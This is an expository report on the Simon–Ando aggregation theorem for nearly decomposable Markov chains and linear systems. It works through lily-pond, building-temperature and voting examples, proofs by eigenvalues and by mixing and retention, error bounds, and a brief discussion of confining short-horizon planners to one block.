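# The Simon–Ando aggregation theorem and the case for confining short-horizon planners to one domain

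## What is a nearly decomposable system, and what is a planning horizon?

A nearly decomposable system consists of groups whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly with members of other groups. The economist Herbert Simon and his graduate student Albert Ando worked out the mathematics of such systems around 1960, with economies in mind. Researchers have since applied it to ecology, computer queueing, brain organisation and urban design, as Meyer and Wessell recount in *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010).

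Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates a nearly decomposable system with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Each cubicle has a thermometer, and the readings vary widely at first. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later, the whole building has nearly one temperature. For example, a room whose three equal cubicles start at 15, 20 and 25 degrees first settles near 20, whatever the temperature next door, and then drifts towards the building's average. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

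A room here is a block, a group of variables that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. The one remaining thermometer reading is an aggregate, a single number that stands for the whole block. Simon summed up the theory in two propositions. Over a short span, each block behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long span, each block depends on the others, but only through their aggregates, so the overall temperature of the room next door matters but the differences among its cubicles do not. Only the first proposition justifies studying one block alone, and only for a short span. Anyone who studies a room for days has to know how warm its neighbours are. Heat is also an unusually simple case, because the flow through a wall is proportional to the difference in temperature. A fire that spreads through a small hole in the same wall does not follow such a rule.

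The building becomes mathematics through a table of numbers, a matrix. Row *i*, column *j* holds the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. Cubicles with no common wall get a zero, a flimsy partition gives a large number, and a room wall gives a small one. If one lists the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall inside squares along the diagonal. Call the upper bound on the numbers outside those squares δ, the coupling. (Simon and many later writers use ε, a letter better kept for the tolerance, the largest error one is willing to accept.)

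The boundaries between blocks depend on the cut-off below which an interaction counts as small. Covalent bonds, which hold atoms together in a molecule, typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. If the cut-off is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the blocks are molecules. A much lower cut-off merges molecules that attract each other into larger blocks.

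Simon granted that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable systems, but he believed that they are common in nature. He also saw them in firms, where departmental boundaries act like the room walls, and in the economy, except that consumption is strongly tied to most other sectors. *Complex systems*, a commentary on his article, disputes his claim about social systems. It argues that a city has some designed parts, such as zoning boards and school systems, but that its crime rates and property values result from many undesigned processes that strongly affect each other. Neither text quantifies how strongly the parts of a city are coupled, which is the point in dispute.

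In biology, one can sometimes write down a system's matrix and check whether it is nearly decomposable. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues studied when an evolving population settles quickly around a local optimum and moves only slowly between optima. Under point mutation, which changes one spot in the genome at a time, a wide range of cases met this condition if the mutation rate was low enough. The condition was hard to meet under recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents.

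### Why Simon and Ando wanted the result

Economists had long studied one market while holding everything else fixed, a method called partial equilibrium analysis and associated with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". Cerina (2005), in *Marshall's ceteris paribus in a dynamic framework*, starts from the classic case, Alfred Marshall's fish market. A cattle disease changes meat and fish prices, and the economist studies only those two markets, although the shock will eventually reach the whole economy. On Cerina's reading, Marshall held that the error from ignoring the wider disturbances was negligible, but never denied that they occurred. Cerina adds that no general rule can settle in advance how small an error must be to count as negligible.

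Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, wanted to justify that habit more rigorously, and they presented their result as grounds for ignoring weak links in partial equilibrium studies. Meyer and Wessell say they also wanted to predict an economy's eventual equilibrium from early observations. Their example is three small countries whose companies trade heavily at home and lightly across the borders. Each country first settles into its own internal pattern, which then persists while the balance between countries shifts.

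Researchers outside economics also hold some variables fixed. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, point to studies of a group that pay little attention to its members' other roles, and to the division of science into disciplines, each of which takes as given what another tries to explain. They warn that if the supposedly fixed variables respond to the ones under study, the results may have little bearing on the real problem. Schlicht (1985), in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*, develops this into the principle that whatever the analyst holds fixed must change slowly compared with the process under study, and that the process must have little effect on it.

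Fisher and Ando say that how weak a link must be depends on the standard of approximation. For every tolerance ε above zero, some non-zero coupling δ is weak enough. The theorem guarantees that such a δ exists, but its size has to be worked out from the system itself. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020) points out that this size may depend on every entry of every diagonal block, so applying the theorem takes full knowledge of the dynamics. That is a drawback for anyone who hoped to study one block without knowing anything about the others.

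### Chains, and how fast they forget

Much of the theory concerns probabilities instead of temperatures. A textbook example, which Leskelä (2012), in *Frog in a lily pond*, programs as a short simulation, has a frog and two lily pads. On any day the frog leaves the east pad for the west with probability 0.2, and the west pad for the east with probability 0.1. Its position from day to day is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. The transition matrix collects the probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state:

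$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Let *x* be the probability that the frog is on the east pad today. Tomorrow's probability is 0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.7*x*. If *x* equals one third, it stays at one third. The pair (1/3, 2/3) is therefore the stationary distribution, meaning that the chain leaves these probabilities unchanged. This chain also approaches them from any start. The difference between *x* and one third is multiplied by 0.7 each day, so it halves about every two days. A frog that starts on the east pad is there *t* days later with probability 1/3 + (2/3)·0.7*ᵗ*.

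The factor 0.7 is an eigenvalue of the matrix, a number by which the matrix multiplies some particular pattern without otherwise changing it. In a Markov chain, the eigenvalue 1 belongs to the stationary distribution, and the others set the rates at which departures from it die away. Departures die away quickly when the eigenvalue is near zero, but when it is just under 1, some feature of the starting state persists for a long time.

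Now add a second, identical pond. The frog jumps between pads as before, but each day there is also a probability of 0.001 that the wind carries it to the matching pad of the other pond. With the states in the order north-east, north-west, south-east, south-west, the matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.7992&0.1998&0.0008&0.0002\\0.0999&0.8991&0.0001&0.0009\\0.0008&0.0002&0.7992&0.1998\\0.0001&0.0009&0.0999&0.8991\end{pmatrix}$$

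The ponds are the blocks. In a Markov chain, the coupling δ is the largest probability per step of leaving a block, here 0.001. Shpak and colleagues write the general case, in this report's notation, as *P* = *P*\* + δ*C*, where *P*\* is a matrix of entirely separate blocks, δ is small, and the matrix *C* gives the pattern of links.

The four eigenvalues are 1, 0.998, 0.7 and about 0.699. The two smaller ones belong to within-block mixing, which takes days. During that time, the frog's position within a pond stops depending on where it started and settles into the pond's own stationary pattern. The eigenvalue 0.998 belongs to movement between ponds, and the influence of the starting pond takes nearly a year to halve. After 20 days, an observer who knows where the frog began can still say with 98 per cent confidence which pond it is in, but can say almost nothing about which of that pond's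 pads it is on beyond the stationary odds. The probability of being in the north pond is then enough to describe the slow part of the chain's behaviour, just as one thermometer is enough for each room.

Besides a small δ, this requires time-scale separation, which means that blocks mix internally much faster than influence passes between them. Suppose the frog leaves its pads with probabilities 0.002 and 0.001 instead of 0.2 and 0.1. The wind is as weak as before, but the eigenvalue for mixing within a pond is now 0.997. The effect of the frog's starting pad takes about 230 days to halve, compared with 346 for its starting pond, so the ponds never reach a stage where they have settled internally but have yet to influence each other.

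### Weak in both directions, or in one

In the building and the ponds, the links between blocks are weak in both directions. Fisher and Ando also studied systems in which the links are weak in only one direction. Their example is a set of numbered arms races. Each country sets its armaments according to what its rivals in the same race hold, and countries in a higher-numbered race may also respond to the stocks in a lower-numbered one. For example, two small countries in one race may respond strongly to two neighbouring superpowers in another, while the superpowers barely respond to them. An analyst can then leave the small countries out when studying the superpowers, but has to include the superpowers when studying the small countries.

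In the stricter vocabulary, a system like this is nearly decomposable, while a system whose blocks are linked only weakly in both directions is nearly completely decomposable. Simon used the shorter term loosely for both, which has caused some confusion. The systems in the 1961 paper are of the two-way kind, so *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) calls them nearly completely decomposable. The difference matters as soon as somebody acts inside a block. For example, a superpower could forecast its own arms race accurately while ignoring its small neighbours, but its actions could still upend their arms races.

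### Planners and horizons

So far, only the wind has moved the frog. If the frog can choose its moves, the chain becomes a Markov decision process, in which the action taken at each step affects both the next state and a reward. Suppose there is no wind, the north pond yields one fly a day and the south pond 1.2, and swimming across takes a day without food. A policy assigns an action to each state, for instance "in the north, cross; in the south, stay". Once the policy is fixed, the process is again an ordinary Markov chain with a transition matrix.

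The best policy depends on the planning horizon *H*, the number of future steps whose rewards the planner counts. Over *H* days, staying in the north brings *H* flies and crossing brings 1.2(*H* − 1). The totals are equal at six days, so a planner stays put if its horizon is shorter than that and crosses if it is longer.

A planner can also discount the future smoothly instead of cutting it off. With an interest rate of ρ per day, a fly *t* days from now counts as 1/(1 + ρ)*ᵗ* of a fly today. All the days after today then have a combined weight of 1/ρ, so 1/ρ works as a rough horizon. In the pond, staying is worth 1 + 1/ρ and crossing is worth 1.2/ρ, so crossing is better whenever ρ is below 20 per cent a day. At exactly 20 per cent, 1/ρ is five days, and adding today gives the same six-day break-even point as a cutoff.

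Short-horizon planners usually replan after every step. They make a plan of *H* steps, take its first action, and then plan *H* steps again. A frog with a five-day horizon will decide every morning to stay in the north, because staying is optimal over the next five days. After a year it will have eaten 365 flies. If it had crossed once, on the first day, it would have eaten about 437.

Simon briefly connected planning horizons with blocks. Fast changes belong to small subsystems and slow ones to the larger systems that contain them, and he noted the common belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they rank in an organisation. He offered no data for this remark about firms, but it suggests a design. If blocks are nearly independent in the short run, a planner that looks only a short way ahead should lose little by knowing nothing outside its own block, which becomes its domain.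 This raises the question of whether one can build a short-horizon planner for one block and confine it to that block.

The proposal rests on two claims, that the outside hardly affects the planner's results and that the planner hardly affects the outside. Simon's rooms satisfy both for the first several hours. But a planner that looks a week ahead may keep replanning for years, well into the period when the blocks do influence each other. Also, the walls in Simon's building are fixed, while the frog's policy determines how connected the two ponds are. If the policy is to stay, the ponds are separate blocks, and if it is to cross, the probability of leaving the north pond is 1.

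## What does the Simon–Ando theorem say, and why is it true?

Simon and Ando's theorem is about systems that nobody controls. The walls of the building stay where they are, and the frog's jumping probabilities never change. Under those conditions, we can use a matrix to state precisely the idea that blocks are nearly separate at first and later affect each other only through their aggregates.

Suppose the states of a Markov chain fall into two blocks. Let the row *x*(*t*) = (*x*₁(*t*), *x*₂(*t*)) list the probability of being in each state at time *t*, with the first block's states first. One step of the chain multiplies this row by the transition matrix:

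$$x(t+1)=x(t)P,\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}P_{11}&P_{12}\\P_{21}&P_{22}\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices *P*₁₂ and *P*₂₁ contain the probabilities of moving between the two blocks. Let *P̃* be a matrix close to *P* with zeros in those two places, so that each block is a Markov chain of its own. The theorem requires each isolated block to converge to a single stationary distribution, *v*₁ for the first and *v*₂ for the second, from any start. This excludes, for example, a block of two states that swap with certainty at every step.

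The theorem is as follows. For every tolerance ε above zero, there are a coupling δ above zero and a time *T*, both depending on ε and on the two isolated blocks, such that every chain *P* that differs from *P̃* by at most δ has these properties:

1. Up to time *T*, the probabilities in each block are within ε of what they would be if the block were isolated.
2. At all times, the total probability in each block is within ε of the forecast from a fixed system with only two variables, one per block.
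3. After time *T*, the probabilities in each block are within ε of the block's total multiplied by its pattern *v*ᵢ.

In *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, Yu and colleagues give nearly the same version. They run the isolated forecast with *P*₁₁ and *P*₂₂ themselves, whose rows sum to slightly less than one, but the two forecasts differ only by the small probability that has leaked out. The theorem also holds for more than two blocks. Simon and Ando described the result as a superposition of two simpler systems, a set of independent blocks (which accounts for the short run) and an aggregate system with one variable for each block (which accounts for the long run).

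The same matrix describes how temperatures change in Simon's building. Multiplying *P* by a column of present temperatures, rather than a row of probabilities by *P*, gives each cubicle's next temperature as a weighted average of the present ones. Repeating either calculation uses the powers of *P*, so whatever holds for the frog's probabilities has a counterpart for the temperatures.

### A chain with four states

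Let block A contain the states A1 and A2, and block B the states B1 and B2. At each step, the process switches to the other state of its block with probability 0.3, crosses to the matching state of the other block with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.699&0.3&0.001&0\\0.3&0.699&0&0.001\\0.001&0&0.699&0.3\\0&0.001&0.3&0.699\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose it starts in A1. The internal imbalance, which is the probability of A1 minus the probability of A2, equals (0.4*ᵗ* + 0.398*ᵗ*)/2. The probability of being in block B equals (1 − 0.998*ᵗ*)/2.

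| Step | Imbalance within block A | Probability of being in block B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 43.2% |

By step 1,000, the process has a 63 per cent chance of having left block A at least once but only a 43 per cent chance of being in block B at that step, because it sometimes returns to A.

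We can compare two simplified forecasts. One treats block A as isolated. The other tracks only the total probability in each block and splits it evenly between the block's two states, since (1/2, 1/2) is each block's stationary pattern. A forecast's error is the largest amount by which it misstates the probability of any set of states. The isolated forecast's error is exactly the probability of being in B, which is 0.99 per cent at step 10 and 1.09 per cent at step 11. The even-split forecast's error at step *t* is 0.4ᵗ/2, which is 1.28 per cent at step 4 and 0.51 per cent at step 5.

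Both forecasts are therefore accurate to within 1 per cent from step 5 to step 10. Only the isolated forecast is that accurate before step 5, and only the even split is after step 10. Any *T* from 4 to 10 satisfies the theorem for a tolerance of 1 per cent. The block totals in this example exactly follow a two-state chain with a crossing probability of 0.001, because crossing is equally likely from every state.

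### Four phases

Simon and Ando's analysis divides the life of such a system into four phases. With the same 1 per cent standard, they fall in the example as follows:

| Phase | Steps | Isolated blocks accurate? | Totals with fixed patterns accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run dynamics | 0 to 4 | Yes | No |
| Short-run equilibrium | 5 to 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run dynamics | 11 to about 1,950 | No | Yes |
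| Long-run equilibrium | After about 1,950 | No | Yes |

During the short-run dynamics, the states within each block move toward equilibrium with one another. In the short-run equilibrium, each block has reached its own pattern and very little probability has moved between blocks, so the system appears to have stopped changing. During the long-run dynamics, the block totals change noticeably, and the states within each block rise or fall together in fixed proportion. In the long-run equilibrium, each of the four states has a probability of one quarter. Meyer and Wessell call the two middle phases "short-term stabilization" and "middle-run evolution".

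Shpak and colleagues use these phases to distinguish decomposability from aggregability. A system is decomposable while one can forecast each block without the others, and aggregable while one number per block is enough to forecast the totals and reconstruct the rest. In general, a system of this kind is at first decomposable but not aggregable. It has both properties during the short-run equilibrium, and afterwards it is aggregable but no longer decomposable.

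The long pause in the middle can mislead an observer about where the process will end up. If the probability of returning from B to A were 0.003 instead of 0.001, with everything else unchanged, the probability of being in B after ten steps would be 0.98 per cent, compared with 0.99 per cent in the original chain. The two chains would be hard to tell apart by watching, yet the altered chain ends with a quarter of its probability in B and the original with half. Dividing both crossing probabilities by a thousand would delay these outcomes but not change them, because the final split depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and not on their size.

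An observer can read off each block's internal pattern during the short-run equilibrium, which makes the final distribution much easier to compute. But the observer still needs the ratio of the weak links, and can get it from the early data only if the measurements are extremely accurate. This qualifies Meyer and Wessell's remark that Simon and Ando proved that the short run completely determines the long-term equilibrium.

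Meyer and Wessell use the theorem in reverse, to find blocks that nobody has identified in advance. They start from a table that records how often various clustering methods put two items in the same group, and rescale it until every row and column adds up to one. In a chain with such a matrix, the stationary pattern of each block is uniform, so if one runs the chain from some starting point, the items whose probabilities become approximately equal belong to the same cluster. The method works in both middle phases, whether those values stay steady for a while or drift together.

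### Tolerance first, coupling second

The order of "for every" and "there are" limits what one can conclude from the theorem. One chooses the tolerance first, so the theorem does not give the error for a given coupling.

In the example, a suitable *T* exists for a tolerance of 1 per cent as long as the crossing probability is at most about 0.0025. For a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 0.00017. A tolerance ten times smaller thus requires links about fifteen times weaker, because the blocks need longer to settle and less may cross between them in that time.

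Now suppose the crossing probability is 0.01, which most people would still call small. The isolated forecast is off by 1 per cent after the first step and 2 per cent after the second, but the even split is not accurate until step 5, so no *T* works. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees a suitable *T* when the coupling is weak enough.

The guarantee covers only approximate standards, as Fisher and Ando point out. It does not hold when the tolerance is exactly zero, because even the weakest link normally changes the probabilities a little.

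Meyer and Wessell measure how weakly the blocks of a symmetric matrix are coupled. Their uncoupling measure is the sum of the entries outside the blocks divided by the sum of all entries, using the split that minimizes this ratio for given block sizes. For the four-state chain it is 0.001. They stress that there is no threshold below which a matrix counts as nearly uncoupled, and that the measure is meaningful only for comparing splits or matrices. Like δ, it does not reflect how fast the blocks mix internally.

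People studying a real system usually know the coupling strength and want to know the error. The existence of some unspecified δ is not enough to conclude that a particular chain's blocks are nearly independent because the links between them are weak. That conclusion requires a numerical error bound or a direct calculation like the one above.

### The proof by eigenvalues

Simon and Ando's own argument uses the eigenvalues of *P*. When the blocks are isolated, each conserves its total probability, so the eigenvalue 1 occurs once for every block. The remaining eigenvalues describe mixing within the blocks and are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Eigenvalues change continuously with the entries of a matrix, so weak links shift each of them only slightly. One stays at exactly 1 because the chain as a whole still conserves probability. With two blocks, the other eigenvalue that was 1 falls just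 below it. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4 without links, and 1, 0.998, 0.4 and 0.398 with them.

One can write the state of the chain as a sum of patterns, each of which shrinks at the rate of its own eigenvalue. With a start in A1, the sum is

$$x(t)=\tfrac14\left[(1,1,1,1)+0.998^t(1,1,-1,-1)+0.4^t(1,-1,1,-1)+0.398^t(1,-1,-1,1)\right]$$

The first pattern is the final equilibrium. The second is the surplus of block A over block B, and the last two are imbalances within the blocks. After ten steps, the imbalances have shrunk by a factor of about ten thousand, while the surplus has shrunk by only 2 per cent. The distribution is then close to (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which is what a chain would reach if it mixed within A and never left.

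The blocks look separate because the two slow patterns, which each span more than one block, cancel each other in block B at the start. They continue to cancel almost completely for a long time because 0.998*ᵗ* stays near 1. The short run lasts until this cancellation fails.

A full proof also has to show that the weak links do not distort the fast patterns much. Shpak and colleagues restate the theorem that Simon and Ando proved for this purpose. For any eigenvalue that belongs to mixing within a block, the part of *P* that goes with it converges to the corresponding part of the isolated system as δ goes to zero. An imbalance that starts in one block therefore stays almost entirely in that block while it dies away.

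As Shpak and colleagues present it, the argument requires the eigenvalues within each block to be distinct. Similar problems can also arise when two blocks share an eigenvalue. In the symmetric example, both isolated blocks have the eigenvalue 0.4, and the two fast patterns extend over both blocks however weak the links are. This is harmless here because both patterns vanish within a few steps and nearly cancel in block B until then.

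The two-variable system for the long run comes from the internal patterns. Once a block has settled, the probability of crossing from block *I* to block *J* in one step is an average over the states of *I*, with the pattern *v* as weights:

$$\hat P_{IJ}=\sum_{i\in I}v_i\sum_{j\in J}P_{ij}$$

For instance, the frog in the lily pond spends one third of its time on the east pad and two thirds on the west pad. If the wind could carry it off only from the west pad, with probability 0.003 a day, the frog would leave the pond with probability 0.002 a day. The internal pattern thus influences the outside through the time the process spends near the exits.

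Shpak and colleagues compare this formula with one that minimises the squared error over all possible states of the system and gives every state in a block the same weight. For the frog, equal weights would yield 0.0015, a quarter too low once the pond has settled. In their numerical work, the Simon–Ando weights estimated the totals well in cases where equal weights were completely misleading. The Simon–Ando weights failed for some other systems, presumably ones whose time scales do not separate well, where equal weights gave reasonable estimates.

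Hartfiel's 1996 proof is qualitative and follows the powers of the matrix. After relatively few steps, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical. Later, the rows of the blocks above and below it become multiples of that shared row. In the example, the first two rows of *P*¹⁰ are both about (0.495, 0.495, 0.005, 0.005), and those of *P*¹⁰⁰⁰ are about (0.284, 0.284, 0.216, 0.216).

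### The proof by mixing and retention

A second proof, by Yu and colleagues, uses hardly any algebra and is based on two properties of a block. Retention is the probability that a process which starts at a random state in the block has not left it by time *t*. Mixing measures how little the process's state at time *t* depends on its starting state, given that it has stayed in the block. Both range from 0 to 1, and Yu and colleagues call the average of the two severability.

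In the four-state chain, retention falls slowly, as 0.999ᵗ, while mixing rises quickly, from 0.80 at step 1 to 0.995 at step 5. Their average rises from 0.90 at step 1 to a peak of 0.996 at step 7, inside the window in which both forecasts work, and then falls to 0.95 by step 100.

The proof starts with a time *T* long enough that the starting state affects the distribution within each isolated block by at most ε. *T* depends only on the blocks and ε, so the coupling δ can be chosen afterwards. The probability of leaving a block within *T* steps is at most δ*T*, which is at most ε if δ is no larger than ε/*T*. Until the process leaves, it moves just as it would in an isolated block, and the first part of the theorem follows. In the example, *T* = 5 and ε = 0.01 give δ = 0.002, slightly less than the 0.0025 that the exact formulas allow.

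For the long run, pick any moment after *T*, however late, and look back *T* steps. The process has probably not crossed since then, because the probability of crossing in any stretch of *T* steps is below ε. If it has not crossed, it has had *T* steps in which to forget where in the block it was. Its position within the block must therefore be close to the stationary pattern. This argument starts afresh at every moment, which is why the third part of the theorem has no expiry date even though thousands of crossings may have occurred. (The small errors from forgetting and from crossing add up to somewhat more than ε, so a careful proof starts with a smaller number.)

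The totals need more care because a tiny error in the crossing probability at each step could accumulate over a very long time. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that a transition matrix never increases the distance between two probability distributions. At time *T*, they replace the actual distribution with a nearby one that contains only the two slow patterns. If both then evolve under the true matrix, they stay at least as close as they were at time *T*. The replacement follows a simple formula with a single decaying term, 0.998*ᵗ* in the example, which a two-variable system can reproduce.

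The proof also yields a result about individual blocks. Yu and colleagues treat a block as an open system, with probability flowing in from outside and back out. If the block has high retention and high mixing at some time *T*, one can neglect its response to an inflow, as seen from outside, up to *T*. Over longer periods, one can replace the block with a single state that passes on a small, fixed fraction of its contents at each step. Each block can have its own *T*, whereas the original theorem requires a common time at which all blocks have mixed and none has leaked much.

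Checking these conditions for a block requires only the transition probabilities out of its own states. That partly answers the complaint that the Simon–Ando theorem requires knowledge of the entire system, but it helps with only one of the two claims behind a confined planner. Those probabilities show how the block passes on what enters it, but predicting how much will enter requires some knowledge of its neighbours.

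### Systems that are not linear

The theorem covers linear systems, in which the next state is a matrix times the present one. Fisher and Ando point out that such a system may also depend on the more distant past, since last year's values can be added to the list of present variables. The theorem also applies to Markov chains, whatever their states stand for, because their probabilities evolve linearly by definition.

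Nonlinear systems need separate arguments. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) showed that when prices in an economy follow a particular class of nonlinear equations from one period to the next, their long-run behaviour resembles that of the linear systems. The result does not extend to nonlinear systems in general.

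Near an equilibrium, a linear approximation can be enough. Yu and colleagues tested this on a standard model of an electricity network, made of three copies of a 24-node grid with a few extra connections. The voltages oscillate according to nonlinear equations. The researchers used a simple Markov chain based on connection strengths to search for blocks, and recovered the three copies. They then simulated the full nonlinear equations with one block collapsed into a single variable. This simplified grid matched the original much better than one in which they collapsed a piece of an arbitrary two-way division. The arbitrary pieces had severabilities of 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.75, 0.75 and 0.81 for the three copies. This is evidence about a grid that starts close to synchrony, where small disturbances have proportionally small effects.

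### Strong links in one direction

In a companion paper, Ando and Fisher extended the theorem to systems with strong one-way links. Fisher and Ando explained the extension to political scientists using their arms-race example and another about voters. The original theorem no longer applies if there is even one strong link from one arms race to another.

In the voting example, people move between parties from one election to the next, with fixed probabilities. (Fisher and Ando count those who vote for no party as supporters of a "Non-such" Party, so that everyone is always somewhere.) Voters often leave minor parties for major ones and seldom move the other way. To put numbers on this, suppose there are two minor parties, C and D. At each election, C keeps half of its voters, loses 20 per cent to D and loses 30 per cent to the major parties. D keeps 60 per cent, loses 30 per cent to C and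 loses 10 per cent to the major parties. Leaving aside the few voters who come back, the matrix for the minor parties is

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.3. The imbalance between C and D therefore dies away quickly, and their combined vote then shrinks by 20 per cent at each election. The eigenvector for 0.8 is (1/2, 1/2), so the two parties' shares become nearly equal. If C starts with 40 per cent of the electorate and D with none, each has about 6.5 per cent after five elections.

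One can therefore calculate the relative strength of the minor parties without looking at the major ones, even though C loses voters to them at three times the rate D does. Fisher and Ando concede that this sounds more paradoxical than it is. Losses to the major parties still affect the calculation, because a party that loses more voters to them keeps fewer. But other movements can offset the difference in losses, and in this example D sends a larger share of its voters to C than C sends to D.

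Fisher and Ando define the cohesiveness of a set of parties as the largest eigenvalue of its matrix. It lies between the lowest and highest shares of voters that the parties keep within the set, which are 0.7 for C and 0.9 for D here. In a chain whose blocks have weak links in both directions, every block has a cohesiveness near 1. The minor parties have a cohesiveness of only 0.8, but their internal pattern still emerges because the second eigenvalue is much smaller.

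If 0.1 per cent of the major parties' voters defect to C at each election, this makes almost no difference for the first five elections or so. But as the minor parties' original supporters drift away, the defectors come to make up most of those parties' remaining voters. After thirty elections, C has about 0.3 per cent of the electorate and D about half that. The isolated forecast is always wrong by less than half a percentage point of the electorate, which is within any reasonable absolute tolerance, but it puts the two parties level when C is about twice as large as D. Whether the approximation is good depends on whether one cares about shares of the electorate or about which minor party is ahead.

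This simplification does not work for the major parties. They start with 60 per cent of the voters and have 89 per cent after five elections, but a forecast that ignored the minor parties would keep them at 60 per cent.

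## How large is the error for a given system?

An analyst of a real system has all or part of its matrix and wants to know how wrong the simple forecasts will be. The Simon–Ando theorem instead starts from a tolerance and guarantees that some coupling is weak enough to meet it. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) addresses the analyst's question by relating the accuracy of the approximation to the coupling δ and two properties of the blocks. The first is conditioning, which is roughly how strongly a small change in a block's entries alters its internal pattern. The second is indecomposability, which is how far the block is from splitting into weakly linked pieces.

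*Near Complete Decomposability* (Truffet, 2016) gives the error of Courtois's method as O(δ), meaning that the error is at most a constant times δ once the links are weak enough. The constant depends on the blocks and can be large.

The frog shows how large. It leaves the east pad for the west with probability 0.2 a day and the west pad for the east with probability 0.1, so an isolated pond has it on the east pad one third of the time. Now suppose that the wind carries it to another pond only from the west pad, with probability δ a day, and always brings it back to the east pad. In the long run the frog arrives on the east pad as often as it leaves, which fixes the share of its time in the pond that it spends there:

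$$\text{share on the east pad}=\frac{0.1+\delta}{0.3+\delta}$$

With δ = 0.003 the share is 34.0 per cent, so the isolated pattern is wrong by 0.7 percentage points, or about 2.2δ. If the frog jumps a hundred times less often, with probabilities 0.002 and 0.001, the isolated pattern is still one third and two thirds. But the true share is now (0.001 + δ)/(0.003 + δ), which is two thirds at δ = 0.003, so the approximation puts the frog mostly on the wrong pad. The error has grown even though the wind is no stronger, because the pond is now close to being two separate ponds with one pad each.

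The error carries over to the block totals. Suppose the frog returns from the other pond with probability 0.002 a day. The isolated pattern implies that the frog spends half its days in each pond. The fast-jumping frog actually spends 50.2 per cent of its days in its home pond, and the slow one 67 per cent.

When blocks mix quickly, the approximation can be excellent. Dayar and Stewart's *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* uses an eight-state chain, originally from Courtois, with three blocks and a coupling of 0.001. The links inside the blocks are mostly between 0.1 and 0.8. The Simon–Ando weights give the first block a long-run probability of 22.25 per cent, and solving all eight equations gives the same figure to two decimal places. For greater accuracy, Courtois derived a procedure that uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors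 of the blocks to produce estimates in δ², and Truffet mentions methods that reach higher powers of δ.

### When blocks mix too slowly

Slow mixing can also ruin forecasts over the medium term. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* contains a four-state chain that Yu and colleagues built for this purpose. With particular numbers put in, and the states in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, it is

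$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.9989&0.0001&0.001&0\\0.0001&0.9999&0&0\\0&0&0.9999&0.0001\\0&0.001&0.0001&0.9989\end{pmatrix}$$

The coupling is 0.001, as in the earlier four-state chain, where the theorem worked well. But the states within a block now switch with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.3, and only one state in each block has an exit.

A process that starts in A1, next to the exit, has a 59.8 per cent chance of being in block B after 1,000 steps. If it starts in A2, the chance is 3.4 per cent. Both starts put all the probability in block A, so a forecast based only on block totals is the same for both, and it is wrong by at least 28 percentage points for at least one of them. With a switching probability of 0.3 and the same exits, the two chances would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

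Yu and colleagues conclude that for a given accuracy, such as 10 per cent, δ must be of the order of the smaller of the two blocks' switching probabilities, so one slow block is enough to spoil the approximation. An analyst who has measured everything inside block A, including its exits, must still know how fast block B mixes to tell whether δ is small enough.

Grouping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 fixes the approximation in this case. Every state then leaves its block with probability exactly 0.0001, and the new block totals follow a two-state chain with no error. A link of 0.001 is the strongest between any two states in this chain, although it looked weak. Whether a link counts as weak depends on the links around it, so small numbers in a matrix are not enough to identify the blocks.

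### Why long-run weights are fragile

The long-run share of time a process spends in each block is the hardest quantity to get right. Abbad and El bahja, in *Policy Improvement Algorithm for Singularly Perturbed Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, explain the problem with an example by Schweitzer. A process has two states and switches from either one to the other with the same small probability at each step. In the long run it spends half its time in each, whether that probability is one in ten or one in a million. If the probability is zero, however, the process stays where it started, so for a process that starts in the first state, the long-run distribution jumps from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0).

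There is no jump at any fixed time. If the crossing probability is one in a million, the isolated forecast is off by only 0.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps, and the starting state's surplus takes about 350,000 steps to halve. The jump appears because we let time go to infinity before we let the link go to zero. So we cannot estimate long-run behaviour by setting the small entries of a matrix to zero, however small they are.

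Even when the links stay in the model, their exact size matters. If a process leaves a block with probability *a* per step and returns with probability *b*, the long-run weight of the block is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If both probabilities are 0.001, the weight is 1/2, and raising *a* to 0.002 reduces it to 1/3. If both were 0.3, the same increase of 0.001 in *a* would lower the weight by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

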